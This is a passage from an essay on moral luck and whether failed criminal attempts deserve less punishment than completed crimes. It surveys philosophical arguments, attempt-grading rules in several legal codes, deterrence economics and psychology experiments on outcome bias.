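Gardner's criticism is sound, but it also applies to some subjectivists. Enoch and Marmor rely on the intuitive appeal of the Control Principle, and an intuition needs independent support as much as a feeling does. If neither side may treat its own reactions as proof, both need an argument that doesn't depend on those reactions.

### If luck in results excuses, what else does?

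Nagel observed that luck affects our intentions as well as our results, and objectivists use this to pose a dilemma for subjectivists. Katz (2000), in *Why the Successful Assassin is More Wicked than the Unsuccessful One*, points out that a gentler upbringing, or a sneeze at the moment of decision, could have kept an assassin from killing as surely as a missed shot. Subjectivists blame the assassin even though he had no such luck before he fired, so Katz asks why they object only to luck that affects where the bullet goes. Gardner considers this regress argument decisive and advises Moore to rely on it.

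Subjectivists therefore seem to face a dilemma. If luck cancels blame, neither gunman deserves any, and if it does not, subjectivists cannot appeal to luck to deny that the death adds to the killer's blame. Moore's remark that a successful murderer controls the killing in the ordinary sense makes the second option easier to accept. The killer aimed, fired and hit, and although a gust of wind could have spoiled his shot, a sneeze could equally have spoiled his decision. We could deny that he controlled the death only by requiring control over every condition it depended on, and Gardner suspects that this requirement is incoherent.

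Kadish gives the usual reply, that people deserve blame for what they choose, however they came to face the choice. Katz explains that, to a subjectivist, making a man's liability depend on where his bullet goes is like making it depend on whether his son commits a murder. Abdul Aziz (2002), in *Punishment as Response to Harm*, finds it arbitrary to exclude luck in results but not luck in choices, because luck shapes choices too. For example, someone who grew up among violent people may reach for a gun where others would argue.

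In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman accepts that luck in results can affect blame, but he does not think the regress argument establishes this. Moore justifies the regress by saying that "luck is luck", so if luck is morally irrelevant anywhere, it is irrelevant everywhere. Hartman points out that this restates the claim in dispute. He uses the name "Asymmetry View" for the position that luck before an action can affect blame but luck after it cannot. He says this is the most popular response to the problem of moral luck.

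Subjectivists can defend stopping at the choice. We blame people for what they do, and there is no contradiction in blaming a man for a choice he would not have faced in a luckier life. But subjectivists who stop there can no longer object that it is unfair for uncontrolled things to affect blame, since a violent upbringing is as uncontrolled as a gust of wind. The regress removes that objection, but it does not show that the death is part of what the killer is to blame for.

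Gardner prefers a slightly different argument, which he developed from a hint by the legal philosopher Tony Honoré. If we had no moral reason to bring about results, we would have no moral reason to try to bring them about either, so someone who ignores results must ignore intentions too. A subjectivist can accept the first half of this. Doctors should try to save their patients because it matters whether the patients live. But it does not follow that, if two doctors do everything right and only one saves the patient, the other deserves less praise.

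### Duff on what failure changes

The legal philosopher R.A. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, argues that whether an attempt succeeds helps determine what the person has done. He considers only last-act attempts that fail because of some outside event, and he sets deterrence aside. In his main example, a man shoots at his enemy, believes he has killed him and is immediately horrified. He then discovers that the shot missed and that his enemy fainted from shock. "Thank God," he may cry, "I didn't kill him." He is relieved for his enemy, but also for himself, because he has not become a murderer. He still has the attempt on his conscience, and he should accept punishment for it.

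Duff thinks that this relief makes moral sense. The man who missed can still make sure that the death never happens, but a murderer cannot undo it even if he repents. Duff also regards a failed attempt as an incomplete action, because people act in order to succeed. He thinks we define ourselves morally by what we actually do as well as by what we try to do.

Duff applies this to sentencing by treating punishment as a way of telling offenders, and everyone else, how serious a wrong was. A court that gave both gunmen the same sentence would be telling them that it did not matter whether the victim lived. By giving the man who missed a lighter sentence, the court tells him that he wrongfully tried to kill someone and, thank God, failed. Duff quotes a judge sentencing a man who had thrown corrosive fluid at a girl without harming her. The judge said the lack of harm was no credit to the man,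 but shortened his sentence substantially because of it.

A subjectivist can share the relief that the victim survived and still ask why it should shorten anyone's prison sentence. Separate convictions for murder and attempted murder already mark the difference, and the judge can express the relief in court. The second chance that failure provides is also a weak reason for leniency, because a man who means to fire again has it too. Duff concedes that his account needs more argument than he gives it, and that it makes punishment depend partly on luck, although both men are liable only because they chose to kill. His argument gives a good reason to keep separate names for murder and attempted murder, which Feinberg would replace with a single offence of wrongful homicidal behaviour, but a weaker reason to give them different sentences.

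### The victim's loss and the offender's gain

Abdul Aziz adopts a formula in which culpability equals blame plus harm. This takes account of the victims, whom comparisons between a gunman who kills and one who misses tend to leave out. Unlike Nagel's multiplication, the formula assigns the gunman who misses full blame for his conduct and makes the one who kills more culpable. Abdul Aziz counts harm because she thinks that a wrongdoer impinges on another person's rights only when the intended harm occurs, so a punch that misses is wrong but does not impinge on the target's rights.

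This understates the wrong done by failed attacks. People have a right not to be shot at, and a gunman violates it even if his victim never hears the bullet. Duff himself says a failed attack does an evil of its own. An objectivist can fairly answer that a victim who dies has suffered a further and much worse violation. But that may affect only what the killer owes, such as compensation to the family, and not how much blame he deserves. The formula adds the harm to the blame, so it cannot settle this question, and it does not specify how many years of prison a death warrants.

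Michael Davis, whom Christopher lists among the defenders of lighter punishment for attempts, says that criminals take an unfair advantage of law-abiding people, who restrain themselves. His essay *Why Attempts Deserve Less Punishment than Complete Crimes* (1986) belongs to a series in which he argues that the punishment should match that advantage. He measures the advantage by imagining a market in licences to commit crimes. The more a licence would sell for, the greater the advantage a criminal takes by committing the crime without one. A licence that covered only an attempt would be worth less than one that covered success, so the attempt deserves less punishment.

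Prices in the market depend on demand, which need not match the gravity of a crime. Many people might bid for a licence to cheat on their taxes and very few for a licence to torture. Even if prices did match gravity, it is unclear that the two gunmen took different advantages, since each freed himself from the same rule when he fired. The killer may have got more of what he wanted, but someone who kills in a rage may get nothing from it that he still values an hour later.

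### Katz's three poisoners

Katz gives examples in which people already accept that lucky results can affect what someone deserves. Frederick Banting won a Nobel Prize for discovering insulin, although one critic described his experiments as wrongly conceived, conducted and interpreted. Nobody thinks that a more careful scientist who missed the discovery deserved the prize instead. But Katz admits that praise may follow different rules from blame, since scientists also get credit for later discoveries they could not have foreseen, while we do not punish killers for further deaths that were unforeseeable.

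He also borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. Katz suggests that someone should feel guiltier about a real murder than about one committed inside the machine. The example is less helpful than it looks, because much depends on what the person believes. If he knows the victim is imaginary, he has not chosen to kill anybody. If he thinks the victim is real, a subjectivist will say that he is as wicked as a murderer.

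Because intuitions about luck are so unstable, Katz's main argument tries to do without them. It compares three poisoners:

- Michael poisons five people, and they die.
- Larry poisons five people intending to kill them, then regrets it and saves them by killing a bystander and transplanting his organs.
- Stephen poisons five people, but the dose is too weak and they live.

Katz judges Michael worse than Larry, because five murders are worse than one murder and five attempts. He judges Larry worse than Stephen, because both tried and failed to kill five people but only Larry killed somebody else. So Michael is worse than Stephen, although they differ only in luck. Katz considers whether "worse than" might not be transitive, but answers that the idea of proportionate punishment would then be incoherent.

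Larry Alexander objects that the comparison between Michael and Larry assumes murders are worse than attempts. If attempts are just as bad, Larry has in effect committed six murders and Michael five. Katz responds by adding Larry Jr., who plans from the start to poison the five and then save them with a sixth person's organs. Larry Jr. never intends more than one death, so even a subjectivist should think him less wicked than Michael. Suppose Larry Jr. decides on the rescue seconds before he injects the poison, and Larry decides seconds after. Katz thinks such a small difference in timing cannot make a large difference in blame. He concludes that Larry must be nearly as good as Larry Jr., and at any rate no worse than Michael.

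This argument depends on treating the injection as just one step among many, from the first thought of poisoning to the moment when it is too late for a cure, but subjectivists have good reason to treat it as more than that. When Larry injected five people, he meant to kill them and had done what he thought would kill them, whereas Larry Jr. never did anything he thought would kill anyone. Similarly, a gunman who fires and one who loses his nerve may be only a second apart, but they have made very different choices.

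Katz's two rankings also conflict unless the deaths already count toward blame. Michael and Stephen made the same choice to poison five people, and neither went on to kill a bystander. If killing the bystander to save the five makes Larry better than Michael, it should also make him better than Stephen. Katz can rank Larry better than Michael but worse than Stephen only because Michael's victims died and Stephen's did not, and a subjectivist does not accept that this matters to blame.

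### Hartman's argument from circumstances

Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* (2017) is the fullest defence of moral luck. It argues that luck in results, circumstances and character can all affect how much blame people deserve. Hartman does not rely on the intuition that a reckless driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who does not, because his opponents dispute it.

Hartman starts instead with two corrupt judges who would both take a bribe, though only one of them is offered a bribe. On Zimmerman's view, they are equally blameworthy because each would have taken the money. Hartman tests that view by asking what it would be like to blame someone for what he would have done. In his example, Charles has never gambled recklessly, but if he lost his job, he would gamble away his family's savings in a casino. He keeps his job and doesn't know this about himself. An angel tells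 his wife, Jan, who blames him for it. Charles finds such gambling repugnant and has made no plan to do it, so he would find her blame unintelligible, and it could not move him to repent or make amends. Hartman takes this as evidence that Charles is not to blame, and therefore that luck in circumstances affects what people deserve.

Hartman argues by analogy from luck in circumstances to luck in results. If the two kinds of case are alike in the ways that matter, someone who accepts moral luck in one should accept it in the other. But the case of Charles gives a subjectivist a reason to distinguish them. Jan's blame fails because Charles has neither done nor decided anything for her to protest about. A man who has been shot at can protest about that, and the gunman will understand him. If the shot kills, the only difference is that the victim's family can also protest about a death. Zimmerman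 would say that the family blames the killer for more, but that he is not more to blame, and Hartman's analogy does not rule that out.

Hartman also tries to explain why so many people feel that the drivers, or the judges, are equally blameworthy. He thinks they are morally equal in another sense, which people mistake for equal blame. Subjectivists explain the opposite intuition in a similar way. They say the killer is responsible for more things, which makes him seem more blameworthy than he is. Each side can therefore explain the other's intuition, but neither explanation shows which intuition is mistaken.

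### Could attempted murder deserve more than murder?

Christopher thinks both sides wrongly assume that only the result could justify punishing murder more than attempted murder. In a real case from Indiana, a man named Smith stabbed his uncle twice in the chest, then wept, threw down the knife and drove his uncle to hospital. The uncle survived. Christopher then invents Smith 2, who stabs his uncle in the same way but walks away and leaves him to die. Smith 2 is more blameworthy because people who endanger others have a duty to help them, and he chose not to. This reason does not depend on luck in results.

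Christopher uses the same duty to argue against subjectivists. Suppose one man stabs his uncle and rushes him to hospital, where he dies anyway, while another stabs his uncle and leaves him bleeding, but the uncle happens to recover. If the effort to help matters and the result does not, the second man deserves more punishment, so subjectivists would have to punish an attempted murder more severely than a murder. Christopher suggests that this is even harder to accept than punishing the two equally, and that it may lead some less committed supporters to abandon subjectivism.

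This conclusion is not a serious problem for them. If we describe what each man did, the one who left his uncle bleeding does seem worse than the one who tried to save him. The conclusion sounds absurd mainly because of the names of the offences. Most objectivists must accept similar conclusions, because if harm is only one of the things that add to blame, other faults can outweigh it. For example, a hired killer whose gun jams may well deserve more blame than someone who kills a dying parent out of pity.

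Christopher acknowledges that his defence of the difference in punishment covers only a narrow range of cases. It does not cover the two gunmen. The man whose victim tripped left no wounded person to help, and if the other victim died instantly, the killer could not have helped him. Smith himself prevented the death, so his attempt was not thwarted. His case supports leniency towards people who undo what they have begun, but not towards people who were merely unlucky.

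### Which arguments need a victim or a guilty conscience?

Moore's argument from guilt depends on wrongdoers who can feel guilty, because their feelings are its only evidence. Part of Duff's argument does too, since his gunman can feel relief only if he has a conscience that a murder would burden. But other people can be glad that nobody died whatever the gunman feels, so the part of the argument based on their relief requires only someone who might have been killed. Duff's account of sentencing, however, assumes an offender who can understand condemnation and might take it to heart. Abdul Aziz's argument depends on the victim's rights, not the offender's feelings. A bereaved family has lost just as much if the killer is incapable of remorse, although this does not settle whether he deserves more blame than if he had failed.

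The regress concerns how far luck affects anything that anyone does, so it requires neither a victim nor guilt. Davis's argument requires an offender who gains by breaking rules that others keep. Katz and Hartman compare how blameworthy people are without appealing to their remorse or to their victims' claims. Christopher's argument requires somebody in danger and an offender who could still help, but the harm need not occur. All of these arguments assume an agent who can deserve blame.

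The arguments that don't rely on a victim's claim or a guilty conscience also do less to show that a death itself adds to blame. The regress argument removes an objection to counting results but gives no reason to count them. Katz's rankings work only for people who already count the deaths, and Christopher's case depends on a later choice. Hartman's analogy doesn't show that someone who is to blame for more things is more to blame. Davis would punish success more because of what the offender gains, regardless of what the victim has lost. The objectivists' most direct reasons appeal to the person who died, or to what a killer with a conscience would feel about having killed that person.

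## How does the law punish attempts, and what does a discount achieve?

Legislators must set a sentence for failed attempts whether or not a death adds to what the killer deserves. According to the textbook section *§ 27.02 General Principles*, English law had no general offence of attempt until 1784, and early on an attempt was only a misdemeanour, however serious the crime attempted. Bittner notes that the case that introduced the offence was probably about an attempt to burn down a house. Modern laws usually tie the penalty for an attempt to the penalty for the target offence, the crime the person was trying to commit, but they differ in how much they take off for failure.

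### Four rules for grading attempts

The Model Penal Code comes closest to treating attempts and completed offences equally. Section 5.05 gives an attempt the same grade as the target offence, except that attempts at the gravest felonies get a lower grade. A court can also lower the grade of an attempt that was inherently unlikely to succeed and posed no real danger, such as trying to kill a neighbour by sticking pins in a doll. The textbook section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* describes the Code's approach as subjectivist nearly throughout, because it targets people who have shown a tendency towards dangerous crime.

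Hawaii adopted equal grading in 1972. The official commentary on Hawaii's *Grading of criminal attempt* (1972) names murder as the only exception and explains that murder had its own sentence, so attempted murder became an ordinary felony of the highest class. Both codes therefore depart from equality in the case subjectivists discuss most, the two gunmen.

California's *Penal Code section 664* generally punishes an attempt with half the sentence for the completed crime. It applies whether the person "fails, or is prevented or intercepted", so a last-act attempt and an interrupted attempt get the same reduction. A court cannot halve a life or death sentence, so an attempt at a crime that carries either usually brings five, seven or nine years. Attempted premeditated murder, however, brings life with the possibility of parole. An attacker who knew or should have known that the intended victim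 was a police officer or firefighter on duty must serve at least fifteen years before release. Justice George, writing for the California Supreme Court, traced the special rule for premeditated murder to a 1986 amendment.

Under England's *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a court can generally impose any penalty for an attempt that it could have imposed for the offence itself, so any discount is up to the judge. A judge must impose a life sentence for murder, but life is only the maximum for attempted murder, and the judge may choose a shorter term.

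Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) also allows, but does not require, the court to punish an attempt more leniently than the completed offence. The court must, however, reduce the sentence of someone who only helped another person commit a crime. Attempts at serious offences, meaning those with a minimum sentence of at least a year, are always criminal, while attempts at lesser offences are criminal only where a statute expressly makes them so. The court may waive the penalty if gross ignorance kept the offender from seeing that the attempt could never have worked. This rule might help the man with the doll, but probably not a man who shoots at an empty bed because he thinks his enemy is asleep in it.

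Suppose the gunman whose victim tripped had planned the killing. In California he could spend his life in prison, and in England a judge could impose a life sentence. A German court could give him the same sentence as a murderer or a lighter one, and the Model Penal Code would grade his crime one level below murder. Most of these laws allow a discount for failure, but only California sets it as a fraction, and that fraction doesn't apply to planned attempts to kill.

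### Why failed treason gets the full penalty

Treason law often treats an attempt as the full offence. The German criminal code defines "undertaking" an offence as either attempting or completing it, and its law of high treason applies to anyone who undertakes to overthrow the constitutional order by force. Someone who attempts a violent coup and fails has therefore committed the full offence.

The main reason is practical. Plotters who succeed take over the courts, so, as Bittner remarks, successful treason is never prosecuted. A discount for failure would therefore go to every traitor a court sentenced. It would also weaken the only legal threat plotters face, which is punishment if they fail.

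This explanation doesn't cover every kind of treason. Bittner mentions attempting to kill the Queen as an exception to the usual treatment of attempts, citing the definition of high treason in Canada's criminal code. The courts would survive the monarch's death and could try the assassin. Legislators presumably thought an attack on the head of state was grave enough to deserve the full penalty whether or not it succeeded. For either kind of treason, the penalty for failure does not show that results are irrelevant to desert, because an objectivist could support it simply to protect the state.

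### Lewis's penal lottery

Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), fully develops the lottery defence that Kadish rejected. He calls the present system a penal lottery because the offender's punishment is partly the risk of a harsher penalty.

Suppose that attempts of a certain kind succeed 40 per cent of the time, and that courts give thirty years for success and ten for failure. Everyone who makes such an attempt then faces the same expected sentence:

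(0.4 × 30) + (0.6 × 10) = 12 + 6 = 18 years

On this view, both gunmen received the same punishment, a 40 per cent chance of thirty years and a 60 per cent chance of ten. The killer then drew thirty years and the other gunman drew ten.

Lewis's own example uses execution for the losers. He begins with an open lottery in which the court matches the offender's risk to the victim's. A man who exposed his victim to an 80 per cent risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means death. A man who imposed a 40 per cent risk draws from four short and six long. Lewis then changes the lottery one step at a time:

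1. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret until sentencing.
2. The official announces the result at once.
3. Winners serve a short prison sentence, so that people still take the trial seriously when they know the defendant will not die.
4. The official replaces the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, and the offender loses if the stand-in victim dies.
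5. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment, so the offender loses if the real victim dies.

The last version is the law we already have. Lewis claims that no step makes the system less just, so the present practice is as fair as the open lottery. The last step also has practical advantages. Nobody has to die in a re-enactment, and the court does not have to decide whether the victim's risk was 80 per cent or 40, or whether "risk" means the objective chance of death or the chance as the offender saw it.

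In the prison version, an attempt with an 80 per cent chance of success carries an expected sentence of twenty-six years instead of eighteen. Lewis would welcome this difference. A man who plans carefully and takes good aim usually wants the death more, and he is more dangerous.

Lewis presents the question of fairness as a dialogue. One speaker defends the lottery because everyone equally guilty faces the same odds under the same rule. This speaker points out that we don't normally try to make equally guilty people suffer equally. A cheerful man doesn't get a longer sentence than a morose one, and if one prisoner develops lung cancer, we don't make the others suffer to match. We also accept lotteries for other burdens that we cannot share out. The other speaker replies that equally guilty people deserve equal punishment, which the lottery does not give them, and that actively making luck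 matter more is different from leaving people to their luck. Lewis thinks the defender is winning the argument but that justice is somehow on the other side. He concludes that the present practice is probably unjust, though he cannot explain why.

Part of the explanation may be that prison sentences are easy to divide. When Roman-style decimation punished a mutinous regiment by killing one soldier in ten, chance decided who died because an execution can't be divided among ten people. But a court can give every attempter eighteen years. Among a hundred attempters, the lottery sends forty to prison for thirty years and sixty for ten, a total of 1,800 years, which is the same as eighteen years each. The lottery therefore treats equally guilty people differently without reducing the total time served. The case for it is stronger in Lewis's version, where the penalty is execution, because that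 penalty is indivisible and, as he remarks, straws and a gallows cost less than a prison.

A student raised a similar objection, according to notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019), asking why we should not reverse the lottery and give the lighter sentence to those who succeed. Lewis had already noticed this possibility, but only for cases where the odds are even or where we do not care about matching the offender's risk to the victim's. The restriction matters because offenders could otherwise shorten their expected sentences by aiming better. If failure brought thirty years and success ten, an attempt with a 40 per cent chance of success would carry an expected sentence of twenty-two years, and one with an 80 per cent chance only fourteen.

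At even odds this problem disappears, because both lotteries carry an expected sentence of twenty years. Yet few people would accept ten years for murder and thirty for attempted murder. This suggests that they favour the present discount because they think the killer did something worse, which is the objectivist claim Lewis was trying to do without.

Another student in the Pomona College class suggested that a lottery might be legitimate if a society lacked the resources to punish everyone equally, because we often distribute scarce things by lot. That could justify a lottery that reduced total imprisonment, but not one that uses as many prison years as equal sentences would.

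### Does a penalty for failing deter anyone?

Some utilitarians have doubted that punishing attempts deters anyone. A person who sets out to kill expects to succeed and has already decided to risk the penalty for murder, so a further penalty for failing should make no difference to him. The textbook's section *§ 27.04 Punishing Attempts* describes this argument and credits H.L.A. Hart with the answer. A would-be murderer may expect to escape if he succeeds but to get caught if he fails, so the penalty for attempted murder can deter him even if the penalty for murder does not.

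The penalty for failed attempts can have a large effect on deterrence. Suppose a man thinks he has a 40 per cent chance of killing his victim. He expects the police to catch him one time in ten if he succeeds, but nine times in ten if he fails, because the victim will be alive to identify him. If murder brings thirty years and attempted murder nothing, his expected sentence is 0.4 × 0.1 × 30, or 1.2 years. A ten-year sentence for attempted murder adds 0.6 × 0.9 × 10, or 5.4 years, bringing the total to 6.6. If attempted murder also brought thirty years, the total would be 17.4. In this example, most of the expected sentence comes from the penalty for failing, so reducing that penalty from thirty years to ten cuts the total by more than half.

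The economist Steven Shavell argues more generally, in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (1990), that punishing attempts raises the probability that offenders face a penalty at little extra expense, because the police come across failed attempts while looking for people who cause harm. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, adds that the benefit is greatest for crimes that take a long time to carry out or often fail, because these give the police more chances to catch someone before any harm occurs. Both Hart's reply and Shavell's argument depend on offenders considering the possibility of failure, which someone certain of success has no reason to do.

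Another argument for leniency is that punishment only needs to stop criminals from profiting. Someone who fails has gained nothing, so the law has no gain to cancel. Lewis answers that such a small penalty would deter only the most calculating criminals, and that punishment also expresses condemnation and protects the public. The argument is weak even on its own terms if successful criminals often escape. A thief who keeps what he steals nine times out of ten will profit overall unless the penalties for the tenth theft, or for his failed attempts, are much larger than the gain from a single theft.

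These replies support punishing attempts but give no reason to punish them less than successes. Lewis points out that attempters don't separately choose whether to succeed, so the law can deter success only by deterring the attempt. There may still be a reason for a discount if the offender has a choice left to make.

### Stopping and trying again

Graded penalties give someone who has begun a crime a reason not to do something worse, an effect called marginal deterrence. The eighteenth-century reformer Cesare Beccaria used this idea to defend lighter sentences for attempts. If a gunman taking aim already faces the penalty for murder, he may as well fire, but a lower penalty for attempts gives him a reason to stop.

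Shavell answers that the law can treat people who abandon an attempt differently from people who are thwarted. Suppose murder carries a sentence of thirty years. If every attempt carried fifteen, a gunman who lowered his rifle would avoid fifteen years in prison. If the law instead let him off for stopping but gave him thirty years when a passer-by stopped him, he would avoid thirty by lowering it. Forgiving people who abandon an attempt therefore gives them a stronger incentive to stop, and it requires no discount for thwarted attempts.

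German law does not punish someone for an attempt if they voluntarily give it up or prevent the crime from being completed. If the crime would have failed anyway, a voluntary and earnest effort to prevent it is enough. To apply such a rule, a court must distinguish someone who changed his mind from someone who stopped because he heard the police coming. Where courts often get this wrong, a general discount for unfinished attempts might protect some of those who stopped voluntarily from full punishment.

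An offender who has completed the last act of an attempt has nothing left to abandon, but may try again. The philosopher John Kleinig described the worry that equal penalties would give an offender every reason to make sure of success, though he did not endorse it as a justification for a discount. On this argument, a gunman who has missed and already faces the sentence for murder would risk no further punishment by firing again. Lewis and Shavell both reply that the law can punish the second attempt as well as the first. In Shavell's example, a first attempt brings five years whether or not it succeeds, and an offender who causes harm on a second attempt gets more.

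The reply works for a five-year sentence but not for a life sentence. Lewis's version depends on two shares of punishment being worse than one, and a man who already faces life in prison for a failed attempt may have nothing more to lose. A discount is therefore useful for the gravest crimes, because it leaves room for a heavier sentence if he goes on to kill. The Model Penal Code keeps a discount for attempts at the gravest felonies, and California allows parole for attempted premeditated murder. Both rules have this effect, whatever their drafters intended. The difference need not be large, and it matters only to an offender who is still free to try again and thinks about the sentence.

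### Failure as evidence of less danger

A failed attempt may also suggest that the offender was less dangerous than one who succeeded, because careful, determined people tend to succeed more often. Lewis agrees that courts should punish careful, determined offenders more, but he thinks it unjust to treat success as proof of those traits, since a half-hearted killer may succeed where a determined one fails. Even if older criminals were more determined on average than younger ones, we would not accept longer sentences based on age.

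Shavell's work leads to a more selective discount. According to the abstract of his 1990 article, the sanction for an attempt can equal the sanction for causing the harm if the court knows everything relevant about what the offender did. If the court knows less, it should try to find out how likely the attempt was to succeed. Someone who has already put a lethal dose in the victim's drink has done nearly all he can to kill, but someone the police stop as he leaves a shop with the poison might never have used it, and a court might reasonably not convict him at all.

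This reasoning fits the discretion of English and German courts better than California's general rule of halving sentences for attempts, because the evidence varies from case to case. The gunman whose victim tripped would get no discount under this reasoning, because the court would know how close he came to killing.

### When the offender cannot pay the full penalty

Shavell compares two ways of penalising conduct that may or may not cause harm, a category that includes attempts. A harm-based penalty applies only if the harm occurs. An act-based penalty applies whenever someone does the dangerous act, and it equals the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). If an act has a 10 per cent chance of causing $1,000 of damage, the law can charge $1,000 when the damage occurs or $100 each time someone does the act.

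In theory, a large penalty imposed only when harm occurs can deter as well as a small penalty for every attempt. If an act has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm worth 100, a penalty of 100 when the harm occurs averages 0.01 × 100 = 1 per attempt, the same as a certain penalty of 1 for every attempt. Either way, a person will go ahead only if the act is worth more than 1 to him. This assumes that he cares only about the average penalty. Someone who dislikes risk will fear the rare large penalty more.

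If he owns only 20, the law can take no more than 20 from him when the harm occurs, so his expected penalty falls to 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. He will go ahead if the act is worth 0.5 to him, even though it imposes an expected harm of 1 on other people. Raising the official penalty to 1,000 changes nothing, because he still cannot pay more than 20. But he can pay a penalty of 1 for each attempt, so that penalty deters him as well as before. Shavell makes the same point with an example in which a person needs assets of only $100 to be deterred under the act-based rule, but $1,000 under the harm-based one.

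The law could also combine the two by taking all 20 when the harm occurs and about 0.81 when it does not. This would restore the expected cost of 1, since (0.01 × 20) + (0.99 × 0.81) ≈ 1. Acts that caused harm would still bring a much heavier penalty than acts that did not, but four-fifths of the deterrence would come from the small penalty on acts that did no harm. Without that penalty, the expected cost would be only 0.2.

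Act-based penalties also have drawbacks. The authority must estimate how likely the harm was and how bad it would have been, without having seen it. A harm-based penalty requires only measuring the damage. In the example, an authority that put the risk at 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent would set a penalty of 0.5, which is too low but still more than the 0.2 that the harm-based rule achieves. The act-based penalty falls below 0.2 only if the authority underestimates the risk more than fivefold. If it overestimates the risk, it will discourage some acts that are worth doing.

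The authority must also detect acts that hurt nobody. If it detects one in ten, it must charge 10 each time to keep the expected cost at 1, and the offender can still pay that. If it detects fewer than one in twenty, the necessary charge rises above 20, which is more than the offender can pay, so this rule fails too. Shavell observes that governments often penalise acts in this way despite these difficulties. Safety, environmental and many financial regulations punish dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt.

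Prison can also deter people who could not pay a large enough fine. Shavell recommends it when fines cannot deter enough, which is more likely when offenders have little money, usually escape detection or stand to gain a great deal. He would first fine offenders everything they own, because prison costs society more than collecting a fine. Prison is limited too, since nobody can serve more than a lifetime. A company cannot be imprisoned, although its managers can, so harm-based fines will under-deter any firm, including an AI developer, that could cause far more damage than it could pay for.

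## Do people judge by outcomes, and is that a mistake?

Both sides of the philosophical debate appeal to what people ordinarily think. Objectivists point out that most of us seem to blame a gunman more if he kills his target than if he misses, and subjectivists reply that we would not do so if we thought about it properly. Psychologists have tested both claims, mostly by giving people short stories that differ only in how they end.

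In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of risky medical and financial decisions and their results. The students had all the information the decision-maker had, yet they rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when things turned out well. The students who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings said they should not. Outcome bias is rating a decision as worse because it turned out badly, when the result adds nothing to what we know about the decision.

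Baron and Hershey's students rated competence rather than guilt. Fiery Cushman's *Crime and Punishment* (2008) measured several kinds of moral judgment separately. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), report that outcomes strongly affected how much blame and punishment Cushman's participants assigned, but only marginally affected whether they thought the action wrong or impermissible. Cushman's explanation is that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the person's state of mind, while blame and punishment also depend on what the person caused.

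### Punishing an unlucky roll

People may answer differently when money is at stake. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) describes a game in which one player divided $10 with another by choosing one of three dice to roll. The selfish die gave the roller all the money on a one to four, split it equally on a five, and gave the other player everything on a six. The second die usually split the money equally, and the third usually gave it all to the other player. The choice of die therefore showed what the roller wanted, but any die could produce any of the three results.

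The other player, the recipient, could then add up to $9 to the roller's payoff or take up to $9 away, at no personal cost. Recipients committed in advance to a response for each of the nine combinations of die and result. Thirty pairs played this version.

On average, recipients gave the roller $4.29 less after a selfish result than after an equal split, but only $1.47 less for choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one. Recipients therefore treated a roller who chose the fair die and was unlucky more harshly than one who tried to take everything and failed. Eleven of the thirty recipients responded only to the result, fourteen responded to both the result and the choice of die, and none responded only to the choice. The other five always gave the roller $9.

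Recipients may have been partly trying to even out the money. To measure this, the researchers had another thirty pairs play with a single die that made all three results equally likely, so the roller had no choice. Recipients still gave $2.17 less after a selfish result. The remaining $2.12 of the $4.29 is the extra amount rollers lost for a selfish result when they had some control over it. That is still more than the $1.47 they lost for a selfish choice.

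In these experiments, one of the closest parallels to someone whose attempt fails is the roller who picked the selfish die but rolled an equal split, and recipients treated him leniently. But a recipient who has just lost $5 is not impartial. Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing bad results may be a useful habit among people who meet repeatedly, because it teaches them to be careful and because intentions are easier to fake than results. If so, the habit could be worth having even if the unlucky roller deserves no more punishment than the lucky one.

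### One mother or two

Most experiments on moral luck show each participant only one ending of a story. They can show that people judge more harshly after reading about a death than after reading about a lucky escape, but not whether anyone would defend the difference. Kneer and Machery therefore compared people who read one ending with people who read both.

In the main story, a mother is about to bath her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one version the mother, Anna, comes back to find her son drowned, and in the other, Beth finds hers standing where she left him. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how wrong it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy the mother was, and how much punishment she deserved. Of these participants, 196 rated only one of the mothers and 95 rated both. The researchers repeated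 the comparison with a toymaker who uses a new supplier's paint without testing it for lead. Three children die of lead poisoning in one version, and the paint is harmless in the other. For this story, 254 people read one version and 320 read both.

For people who read only one version of the story, the table shows the difference between the two groups' average ratings in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. The table also shows the share of people who rated the two agents identically after reading both versions.

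| Judgment | Mothers: gap between single-story readers | Mothers: identical ratings from people who read both | Toymakers: gap between single-story readers | Toymakers: identical ratings from people who read both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 89% | 0.36 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 87% | 0.33 | 83% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 64% | 1.07 | 55% |

People who read only about the death judged the mother more harshly than people who read only about the escape. But the great majority of those who read about both thought Anna and Beth equally blameworthy. Even so, more than a third of the people who read about both mothers, and nearly half of those who read about both toymakers, gave the two characters different punishments.

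Someone who rates two mothers one after the other may give matching answers just to look consistent. Kneer and Machery also asked the question directly. Of 89 people, 87 per cent agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, but only 52 per cent agreed that she deserved just as much punishment. They asked another 121 people about two unnamed people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind, with results that differ only by chance. About three quarters said the two were equally blameworthy, and just over half said they deserved equal punishment. The pattern therefore held across more than one way of asking, although all the participants were Americans recruited online.

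The choice of words may matter more. Cushman asked about "blame" and found that the answers resembled those about punishment, whereas Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" people were and found that the answers resembled those about wrongness. Cushman pointed out this difference in wording to them, and they mention unpublished results suggesting that outcomes affect answers about "blame" more than answers about who is "blameworthy". Blaming someone can mean being angry with them as well as judging them, so the two words may refer to different things.

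### How a death makes a mother look careless

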